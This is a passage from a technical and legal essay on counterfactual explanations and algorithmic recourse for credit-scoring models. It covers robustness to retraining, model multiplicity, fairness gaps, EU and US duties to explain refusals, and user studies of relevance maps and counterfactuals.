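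These savings assume that the causal equations are right, and the researchers had estimated them with simple linear regressions. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations. More data do not solve this, because two sets of equations can fit every observation and experiment equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened to a particular person.

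They then simulated loan applicants with known equations and checked how often advice worked. Advice based on a fitted linear causal model succeeded for 19% of applicants when the lender used logistic regression, 80% with a neural network and 94% with a random forest. The team's own methods allow for uncertainty about the equations by requiring

expected model output − γ × standard deviation of the output ≥ 0.5

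A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. These methods worked for 93% to 100% of applicants. With logistic regression, the changes they recommended measured 16.6% to 23.7% on a scale based on each feature's range, compared with 15.8% for a method that knew the true equations.

All of these methods still depend on knowing which features affect which. A lender without a causal model can at least ask how the applicant plans to raise their income and run the network on the complete application that would result.

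### When the lender retrains the model

Acting on advice takes months, and lenders update their models. If retraining moves the weight on h2 from −3 to −3.5, an applicant who has reached an income of 32,500 euros with the same employer now scores

2.25 − 3.5 × 0.75 = −0.375

and the lender refuses the loan again. An income of 33,333 euros would have been enough under both models.

Robust recourse looks for a change that works for a whole set of possible models. One early method, ROAR, considers all models whose weights lie within a fixed distance of the current ones and prepares for the worst. If the weight on h2 could fall as far as −w, the applicant would need an income of

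(1 + 4w)/(1 + w)

in units of 10,000 euros. This is 3.25 for w = 3, 3.33 for w = 3.5 and 3.4 for w = 4. It never exceeds 4, because h2 is inactive at that income and its weight no longer matters. Other weights could still change, so even 40,000 euros is not safe against every retrained model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to be robust, using two versions of a German credit dataset as the earlier and later data. With a neural network, between 34% and 100% of the advice was valid under the later model, depending on the method. ROAR reached 68% and LARR reached 100%. But LARR found no valid counterfactuals for a neural network on the COMPAS data, so its result on the credit data can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

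Even without new data, a lender could have trained several equally accurate models that give some people different decisions. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much harder it is to find changes that work for all of them. The paper tested 24 linear models on German credit data, limiting the total change to two standard deviations. On average, 92.5% of cases had a change that worked for a single model. For 64.4% of people, every model had a change that worked, but the change could differ between models. For 57.2%, one change worked for all 24 models. Raising the limit to five standard deviations increased that last share to 99.7%, so robustness was achievable in this case for people who could make large changes.

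Jabbari's algorithm works like a game. One side proposes a change to the applicant's features, and the other gives more weight to the models that respond worst to it:

new weight of model i ∝ old weight × e^(η × loss of model i)

The loss is high when model i gives the changed application a low score, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The next proposal then has to score higher on the models that gave low scores.

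A change that works on known models may fail on new ones. In a test on the German data, 94% of people could get a favourable decision from all 12 neural networks with a change of at most three standard deviations. When Jabbari tested the smallest such change for each person on 50 newly trained networks, none of the changes worked on all 50. Jabbari's own method also had a 94% success rate on the 12 networks, and it still had a 20% success rate on the new ones because it continues past the first point that every known model accepts.

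*ElliCE* (2026) protects against models outside a fixed list by considering a continuous region of nearly optimal models around the trained one. Jabbari compared the two methods on 50 new linear models drawn from such a region. On one credit dataset, ElliCE's advice worked on all 50 models in 99% of cases and Jabbari's in none. On the German data, with a limit of five standard deviations, ElliCE's advice worked on all 50 in 27% of cases and Jabbari's in 99%. A lender would have to test both methods on its own data before choosing.

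### Advice that allows for small deviations

People rarely hit a target exactly. An applicant may earn slightly less than planned or have a little more debt by the time they reapply. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, therefore look for a region in which every point leads to approval. Their example of the resulting advice is a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200. The search solves

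minimise d(x, x̂) subject to h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

Here x̂ is the original application, h is the model's output, τ is the approval threshold and ρ is the size of the deviations that the advice must tolerate. There are infinitely many deviations, so the algorithm keeps a list of them and alternates between two steps. It finds the point nearest to x̂ that is still approved under every deviation on the list, then finds the deviation that lowers h the most at that point and adds it to the list. It stops when no deviation leads to a refusal.

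Suppose each of the refused applicant's features may deviate by 0.05, which is 500 euros of income or debt or about 18 days in the job, and only the target income can change. The first proposal is an income of 32,500 euros. The worst deviation is 500 euros less income, 500 euros more debt and 18 days less in the job, which gives a score of −0.6. With the next proposal, 34,000 euros, the applicant would still be accepted under this deviation. The advice is to earn between 33,500 and 34,500 euros, with debt between 19,500 and 20,500 euros and time in the job within 18 days of a year.

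How large ρ should be depends on how far people tend to miss. If deviations in k features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance that all of them stay within the region is

[2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1]^k

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ twice as large as σ, this is 87% for three features but only 39% for 20. The true chance of approval can be higher, since a person may leave the region without crossing the decision boundary.

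Maragno and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one on 10 cases for each neural network. Their method found a region of the required size every time except in one test, where 20% of the searches ran out of time. The earlier method did so in 0% to 40% of cases with the larger of the two region sizes. In their other tests, many searches did not finish within the 1,000-second limit, including 10 of 20 for a network with 100 hidden neurons on data with 34 features, and all 20 for 100 boosted trees on diabetes data with ρ = 0.05.

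A region does not protect against retraining. Suppose a model ignores a feature, and retraining gives that feature a small negative weight. If an applicant has a large value of it, their score can drop by more than the region allowed for. In the loan network with a weight of −3.5 on h2, an income of 34,000 euros still leads to approval if debt and time in the job are exactly as planned, but the score is −0.375 in the region's worst corner.

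### What the margin costs the applicant

| What the advice has to withstand | Income needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 32,500 euros |
| Weight on h2 moves to −3.5 | 33,333 euros |
| Each feature deviates by up to 0.05 | 34,000 euros as the target |
| Applicant changes jobs | 35,000 euros |
| Applicant changes jobs and weight moves to −3.5 | 35,556 euros |

The last row requires a raise of 5,556 euros, more than twice the original 2,500. If the model stays the same and the applicant keeps the old job, 3,056 euros of that raise will have been unnecessary. Someone who could get a raise of 2,500 euros but not 5,556 might give up because of the safer advice.

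On real data the margin can be far larger. In the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, ROAR's counterfactuals for the neural network on credit data were about nine times as far from the applicant as those of the 2017 search (1.58 against 0.17). They also changed all 20 features, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as fixed. Such advice would fail the first check even if it still worked after the model was retrained.

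The lender could take on part of this risk by promising to honour its advice for, say, a year, even if the model changes. The applicant would then need only 32,500 euros, plus a margin for the effects of their own actions.

### Who chooses among the valid changes

Several changes can pass every check. Ustun and colleagues propose giving applicants a list, called a flipset, of the easiest change for each combination of features. The solver finds one change, excludes that combination and repeats. In a hypothetical example from their paper, an applicant can close two of five credit cards, reduce debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

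Someone has to decide how to measure the difficulty of each change. Ustun and colleagues measure it in percentiles and by default treat a shift of one percentile as equally hard for every feature. Applicants know better what is hard for them, but the lender runs the search. A bank that sells savings accounts also has a reason to list opening one as its first suggestion. Applicants have more control if the lender asks them before the search which features they can change, then shows them several results instead of one.

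If the applicant follows a short list of changes but also changes a feature that it does not mention, the lender may refuse again. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same as well, or building in a margin.

### Equal scores and unequal burdens

A second applicant has an income of 10,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 euros and two years in the job. This person also scores −1 and needs 2,500 euros more income, but that is a raise of 25%, compared with 8% for the first applicant. A fairness check that compares only scores or approval rates would miss this difference.

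Ustun and colleagues showed how training data can create such gaps. They trained one credit model on people of all ages and another only on people 35 and older, and set both to approve 10% of cases. The median effort that young adults needed for approval was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Effort also differed between men and women under a model that did not use gender, even among people with similar predicted risk.

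Requiring advice to be robust can widen the gap between groups in how often it succeeds. Jabbari required advice to work on 24 linear models and compared success rates for people under 40 with those for older people. On one credit dataset, the difference was 36.7 percentage points, which fell to 19.6 when people could make changes twice as large. On the COMPAS data, allowing changes twice as large instead increased the difference between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the confidence intervals were wide, so these figures are better evidence that gaps exist than of their size.

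### Misleading counterfactuals and leaked models

A lender could build a model whose counterfactuals conceal favouritism. Adding three neurons to the loan network is enough:

60·ReLU(2.99 − x1) − 120·ReLU(2.97 − x1) + 60·ReLU(2.95 − x1)

This term is 0 for incomes above 29,900 or below 29,500 euros and reaches 1.2 at 29,700. An applicant who reports 29,700 euros instead of 30,000 therefore scores −1.12 + 1.2 = 0.08 and gets the loan. A search that follows the gradient from 30,000 euros moves upwards and still returns 32,500 euros. The lender could tell only favoured customers about the 29,700 figure, and an audit that compared everyone's counterfactuals would find nothing wrong.

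An exact search would expose this trick, since the nearest approved income is now less than 300 euros away, and running the model at many closely spaced incomes would expose it too. An auditor should therefore not rely on the lender's own search.

Honest counterfactuals can reveal more than the lender wants to disclose. The refused applicant could reach a score of 0 with 0.25 more income, 1/7 less debt or one more year in the job. Dividing 1 by each of these numbers gives 4, 7 and 1, the relative weights of the three features. If the lender used a scorecard, one letter listing these three options would reveal the whole decision rule. With the network, the letter reveals only the part of the rule that applies when both neurons are active, but letters to other applicants would reveal the rest.

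Ustun and colleagues mention a German project that crowdsourced data to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score. They suggest calculating the minimum number of counterfactuals someone would need to reconstruct a model. Rounding up also helps, because advice to earn 33,000 euros reveals less about the model than advice to earn 32,500, and it gives the applicant a small margin.

### A better score or a better borrower

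Even advice that leads to approval may not make an applicant more likely to repay. One man's flipset in the paper by Ustun and colleagues listed borrowing less, over a shorter period, and getting a telephone. The smaller loan is easier to repay, but a telephone probably makes no difference. Similarly, an applicant could raise their bank balance by borrowing from family, an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, but they would then have a debt that the model's data may not include.

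Ustun and colleagues suggest running the search twice, once with only the features that affect creditworthiness and once with features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If the second search finds much easier changes, people can raise their scores more easily by gaming the model than by becoming more creditworthy. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) aims for advice that makes people more likely to repay. That requires knowing what causes people to repay, which is harder to establish than what raises a score.

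The consequences also affect people who never received the advice. Altmeyer found that minimising the effort required of each individual neglects hidden harms that recourse imposes on others. For example, if many applicants rise just above the threshold without becoming better borrowers, some will default, and the next applicants may face stricter requirements once the model is retrained on those records. A lender can check for this by comparing repayment rates between people who followed its advice and other borrowers with the same score.

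## Meeting legal duties to explain a decision

A lender that refuses an application often has a legal duty to explain the refusal, whether or not the applicant can do anything about it. In the European Union, the explanation must let people understand and contest an automated decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons for the refusal. These rules do not name a technical method, so the lender must work out whether relevance scores or counterfactuals would satisfy them.

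### A refused phone contract

The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency argued in court that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more, but lost in 2019. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court considered too little for her to understand the score. The information even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided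 that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

An expert for the Vienna court had proposed that the agency disclose a long list of information, including the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

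Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The right is mainly meant to help people express their view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. People must be able to tell which of their data a company used, and the complexity of a model does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

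Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is therefore not enough, because most people could not understand either. A lender could not comply by sending the applicant its network's weights or a record of how LRP passed relevance from neuron to neuron.

The CJEU also said that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is effectively a counterfactual. But the CJEU left the decision to the Vienna court and did not specify which changes a company has to mention, or how many, so a lender cannot assume that a single counterfactual always satisfies the GDPR.

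The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit agency's score is such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An agency can therefore have a duty to explain even when a phone company or lender formally makes the decision.

### Trade secrets and outside checks

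If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access if it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

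This procedure could also help check explanations, because an authority that gained access to the model could test whether a counterfactual is the nearest one and whether the lender designed the model to produce misleading counterfactuals.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems for assessing credit and for employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played in the procedure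 and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a loan officer decides with the help of a score.

However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence. From 20 November 2026, this directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The words "to the extent" leave some room for disagreement, since the directive does not expressly mention the system's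 role in the procedure. Article 86 is more likely to matter for a job-seeker rated by an algorithm.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the regulation did not amend it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also notes that this general date is unchanged.

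The right may still have little practical effect before December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that none of the systems in Annex III legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would free a private lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an older system's design largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

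### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the central rule that these reasons must be specific. Lenders cannot just mention internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter that gave only the loan applicant's score of −1 would be unlawful.

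*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the lender's reasons to be factors that the scoring system actually used. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without adding that it was too short. In this respect, the US rule requires less than the GDPR.

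The CFPB accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, then list the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. These comparisons are straightforward for a scorecard, but a neural network does not give separate points for each factor.

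Using relevance scores in place of points can produce the wrong reasons for a decision. Suppose again that the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 euros and has been in their job for two years.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's relevance, basic rule | 12 | −14 | 1 |
| Average applicant's relevance, basic rule | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Rise in the refused applicant's score if the feature were average | 4 | 4 | 1 |

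Comparing the first two rows suggests that the refused applicant did better than average on income, despite earning 10,000 euros less, because the higher debt activates h2. The last row avoids this problem because it was calculated by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. In that row, income and debt rank equally as reasons for refusal. The CFPB comment does not discuss neural networks, but this calculation is closer to the methods it accepts than a comparison of relevance scores is.

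In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that a lender could not use the excuse that its model was too complex to explain, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance, as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports.

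The duty remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than the circulars. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation from 21 July 2026, including those on discouraging applicants and on policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The official interpretation makes no exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for its model's decisions cannot comply. State law may add duties. From 1 January 2027, for example, Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions.

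### Two notices for the refused applicant

A notice based on relevance scores might read:

> We have refused your loan application. An automated system gave it a score of −1, and we approve applications that score 0 or above. Your debt of 20,000 euros subtracted 14 points, your income of 30,000 euros added 12 points and your one year in your job added 1 point.

A notice based on a counterfactual might read:

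> We have refused your loan application. An automated system made this decision using your income, your debt and how long you have been in your job. It would have approved the application if your income had been 32,500 euros instead of 30,000 and everything else had stayed the same.

| Requirement | Relevance notice | Counterfactual notice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: which data the lender used | Meets it | Meets it |
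| GDPR: a clear account of how the lender used them | Doubtful | Meets it if the court accepts one change as enough |
| Consumer Credit Directive: logic, risks, significance and effects | Leaves out the risks | Leaves out the risks and most of the logic |
| AI Act, where it applies: role of the system and main elements | Probably meets it | Gives the role, but not the importance of debt |
| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Gives debt, but presents income as favourable | Leaves out debt as a reason |

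It is doubtful whether the relevance notice satisfies the GDPR, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. LRP calculated the −14 points for debt after the decision, so they were not part of that procedure, and a different propagation rule would have produced a different number. An applicant would probably also conclude that clearing the debt would add 14 points, when it would add only 5. The counterfactual does not have this problem, because it reports the result the network would have produced for different inputs.

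For a US lender, the counterfactual notice is riskier than the one based on layer-wise relevance propagation, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a decision and the nearest counterfactual can leave one out. In this case, the applicant's debt was twice the average and mattered at least as much as income, but the counterfactual notice lists it only as something the system considered.

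A better notice would name debt and income as the main reasons and add a second counterfactual, a debt of 18,500 euros. It would also state whether an employee had reviewed the decision, and for EU consumers, it would need to describe the risks. Lenders could use a standard template for this. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that legal explanations do not always have to be fully personalised and a company may write them for an average customer.

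### The legal argument for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 with these legal debates in mind. They argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it and tell them what would have to change for a better result. In their view, a counterfactual could do all three "without opening the black box". The refused applicant can understand that an income of 32,500 euros would have been enough without knowing how a neural network works, and the lender does not have to publish its network.

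The CJEU's remark about varying the data fits this proposal well, particularly its first purpose, helping people understand a decision. The third purpose, showing them what would have to change to get a different result, has the practical problems that research on recourse tries to solve. The second, giving them grounds to challenge the decision, is the most disputed, and the CJEU gave it the most weight. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that the 2017 paper never specified when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

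### Complying without helping the applicant

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies formally comply with transparency rules while people learn nothing they can use. Some explanations contain too little, such as a statement that an AI system was involved. Others give formulas and weights without connecting them to the person's situation.

The paper's main distinction is between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. A lender might tell a refused applicant that their age, 55, contributed 40% to the refusal, or that it would have approved someone aged 50. Both statements may describe the model correctly, but neither gives a legal reason why age should count. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. For consumer credit, the standard could come from the Consumer Credit Directive,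 which limits assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate. The lender would then have to report that the network used, for instance, the applicant's years in their job, and also justify using that information.

Górski bases this on legal analysis and experience of developing explainable systems, not on measurements of how often explanations fail people. Górski also accepts that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which someone could use in court. A technical explanation is still useful for legal justification, because people can only ask a lender to justify using a factor if they know the model used it.

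### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts a lender's refusal and asks what to change. One who contests the refusal believes the lender made a mistake, and needs evidence that the decision was wrong by the lender's own standards.

The paper defines two such standards. A refusal misjudges the person if they would in fact have repaid the loan. It misjudges the evidence if their true probability of repayment, given their features, is above the lender's threshold:

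correct decision = approve if P(repayment | features) > τ

The lender does not know the future or this probability. It bases its decision on its model's estimate and whatever data it has recorded, and either can be wrong.

A counterfactual cannot prove either kind of mistake. The refused applicant might argue that someone with 2,500 euros more income is so similar that both should get the same decision. If that is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant without showing that the applicant's own refusal was an error. They draw an even weaker conclusion about LIME, which shows how the model's output responds to each feature in cases close to the applicant's. If LIME showed that a larger loan request raised the chance of approval, the model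 would probably be inaccurate somewhere, but the refusal could still be right. They do not discuss LRP, but the scores from its basic rule are slopes multiplied by feature values, so the same objection applies.

They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse its decision:

- **Conflicting models.** Equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant. If the lender could just as well have used a network with a weight of −2 on h2 instead of −3, the applicant would have scored 0 and received the loan.
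- **Incorrect data.** The lender recorded a debt of 20,000 euros, but the applicant owes only 18,000. With the correct figure, the score is 0.4.
- **Evidence the model ignored.** The applicant has large savings, which are not among the network's three features.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this for incorrect data, because the CJEU confirmed that people can obtain their personal data to check whether the data are correct. This right is separate from the right to an explanation, but the two complement each other. For example, an applicant could see from the data that their recorded debt is 2,000 euros too high, and learn from a counterfactual for debt that correcting it would reverse the refusal.

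The paper deliberately does not consider challenges to the lender's standards themselves, which also limits its criticism. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more broadly, as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. Under that definition, a counterfactual that reveals discrimination by nationality would give an applicant grounds to contest the refusal, even if they would never have repaid the loan.

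## Presenting explanations to people without technical training

The EU's highest court wants explanations of automated decisions to be easy to understand, but only experiments can show whether people understand them. In the most informative experiments, participants see explanations for some of a model's decisions and then predict its decisions in new cases, or do another task that gets easier once they understand the model. Many studies only ask people how satisfied they are or how well they think they have understood. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, warn that such answers can mislead, because people overestimate their understanding of complex mechanisms. They also cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any test with users.

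### Predicting a classifier from its relevance maps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave 64 people a prediction task with LRP maps. The classifier was a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Participants looked at 14 new photographs, seven in a cat task and seven in a horse task, and predicted whether the network would detect the animal. They earned £8, plus 50 pence for every correct answer.

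To help participants make their predictions, each photograph came with 12 similar ones from the training data and the network's result for each. Half of the participants also saw relevance maps for these examples, with red for evidence in favour of the label and blue for evidence against it. Independently of this, half saw a bar chart of the network's scores. Nobody saw a relevance map for the photograph they had to predict, since that would have revealed part of the answer.

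People with maps were right for 60.7% of the photographs (8.5 out of 14), compared with 55.1% (7.7 out of 14) for people without them (p = 0.045). The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither maps nor charts changed how confident people were. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have required no insight and scored 71%, higher than either group.

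Participants had particular trouble with the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they were right about 79.4% of the photographs that the network classified correctly, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. With maps, they were right about 49.2% of the false alarms and 43.8% of the missed animals. People expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. The researchers caution that their design does not allow firm conclusions about each type of mistake. Missed animals were probably difficult partly because their maps highlight very little, which leaves viewers hardly anything to interpret.

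The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When asked which features the network responded to, participants with maps mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colours. This focus is useful if the network relies on features that a map can highlight. But a map cannot highlight the contrast or lighting of a whole picture, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from such properties even when they matter.

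The participants all had a technical background, so laypeople may do worse than the results suggest. But the maps may have been part of the problem. They were made with the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which Sixt and colleagues found to be almost insensitive to the last layers of VGG-16. The experiment cannot separate people's difficulty in reading maps from faults in the maps.

### How people misread relevance maps

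People often mistake the area a map highlights for the reason behind the decision. In one of the study's examples, the map highlighted the lines below a train, which suggests that the network recognises trains by their rails. But in another photograph, edges that only looked like rails caused the network to detect a train that was not there. *GANterfactual*, which compared explanations of medical images for non-experts, criticises LRP and LIME for leaving users to work out why a highlighted area mattered. Its participants were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual images, which show how the picture would have to change to alter the decision.

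People may also assume that a network has recognised an object because the map covers it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe a network that labels a picture of a beagle "grass". If the map covers the dog, a viewer would probably conclude that the network's answer was "beagle". The researchers showed participants Grad-CAM maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and asked whether each map matched the object in the picture. The drawing style significantly affected their answers. Participants also accepted maps that spilled over the object's edges more readily than maps that covered only part of it, and they preferred maps whose values were mostly very high or very low. A designer could therefore make a map look more convincing without changing the model.

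Strong colours are also easy to mistake for certainty. Software often scales the colours to the largest relevance in each map, so they show only how the relevance is divided. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 3,000 euros, a debt of 2,000 euros and about five weeks in the job, each a tenth of the refused applicant's figure. The loan network gives a score of −0.1 instead of −1, and the basic rule's relevances are 1.2, −1.4 and 0.1 instead of 12, −14 and 1. With scaled colours, the two maps look identical, although one application missed the threshold by ten times as much as the other. Printing the score and the threshold next to the map would show the difference.

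Finally, people can mistake relevance for a cause in the real world. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop. That may be true, but the attribution only shows that the model's output depended on the blood pressure reading.

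Only the effect of drawing style was tested in a controlled experiment. The mistakes about colour and causes follow from what the maps leave out, and none of these studies measured how often people make them.

### Whether counterfactuals match the way people ask why

Miller and Byrne both made the psychological argument for counterfactuals in 2019 that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and a counterfactual answers that question.

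*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) reviews the evidence on how people think about alternatives. After a bad outcome such as a failed exam, people often imagine how it could have turned out better, which can help them avoid the same mistake. They also understand counterfactual sentences very quickly. In an eye-tracking experiment, participants heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. They looked back and forth between a picture of the flowers and the same picture crossed out, so they were considering both the imagined situation and the real one. When they heard a factual version, they looked mostly at the picture that was not crossed out.

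People also tend to imagine changing what someone could control. In another experiment, participants read about a friend who chose one of two sealed envelopes, found a multiplication too hard to do in her head in 30 seconds, and missed out on a prize. When participants completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if…", most wrote that she should have chosen the other envelope. When the sentence began "it happened because…", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as things within it.

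This fits well with advice about debt or income, which an applicant can influence. But a counterfactual is not the natural answer to every "why". In another study, participants who wrote diary entries about fictional events gave far more causal explanations than counterfactual ones. An applicant who asks why the lender refused may therefore also want to know the causes, including those that nobody can change. US lenders must give their principal reasons for a refusal, which meets this need better than a single counterfactual does.

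### What people can do after reading counterfactuals

Warren and colleagues tested the psychological argument on 127 volunteers. Their fictional app, SafeLimit, judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. In the first phase, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. A second group read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A third group read only that John was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone predicted the app's answers for new people without feedback or explanations.

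The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the group without explanations, but no more accurately than the causal group. People still found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more. A lender that chose based on customers' preferences would pick counterfactuals, although customers would understand the system equally well with either.

According to Warren and colleagues, Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap between how well people believed they understood a system and how well they performed. Participants in the 2021 study used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some received contrastive rules, which resemble counterfactuals, and others received examples. Neither group predicted the correct dose better than people without explanations. People with rules could identify the decisive feature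 more easily and believed they understood the system better, but they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

Results were more favourable in a game designed by Kuhl and colleagues. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), novices play zookeepers who must work out which plants to feed a pack of aliens. The pack grows after a good meal and shrinks after a bad one. Nobody knows anything about alien diets beforehand, so any improvement comes from playing. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that players performed better with counterfactuals and found the explanations more useful. A second study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), found that players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This complicates the case for plausibility, although realism may matter less in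 an invented world, where players can't recognise an unrealistic case.

Counterfactuals can therefore help people learn how a simple system behaves, but there is only weak evidence that they help more than a plain statement of causes. Participants in the SafeLimit study read 40 explanations, each followed by another chance to practise, whereas someone refused a loan gets one letter. The results apply more directly to a loan officer who uses the same model every day than to an applicant.

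### Single counterfactuals and ranges

A counterfactual can also give a range of values that would all change the outcome. Röber and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 236 people recruited online. The participants estimated house prices in the Netherlands with the help of a model that used ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups:

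- no explanation, only the model's prediction
- importance scores for the features, calculated with SHAP
- a single counterfactual, showing a change that would lower the predicted price by 50,000 euros
- a range for each feature instead of a single value, calculated with the method of Maragno and colleagues

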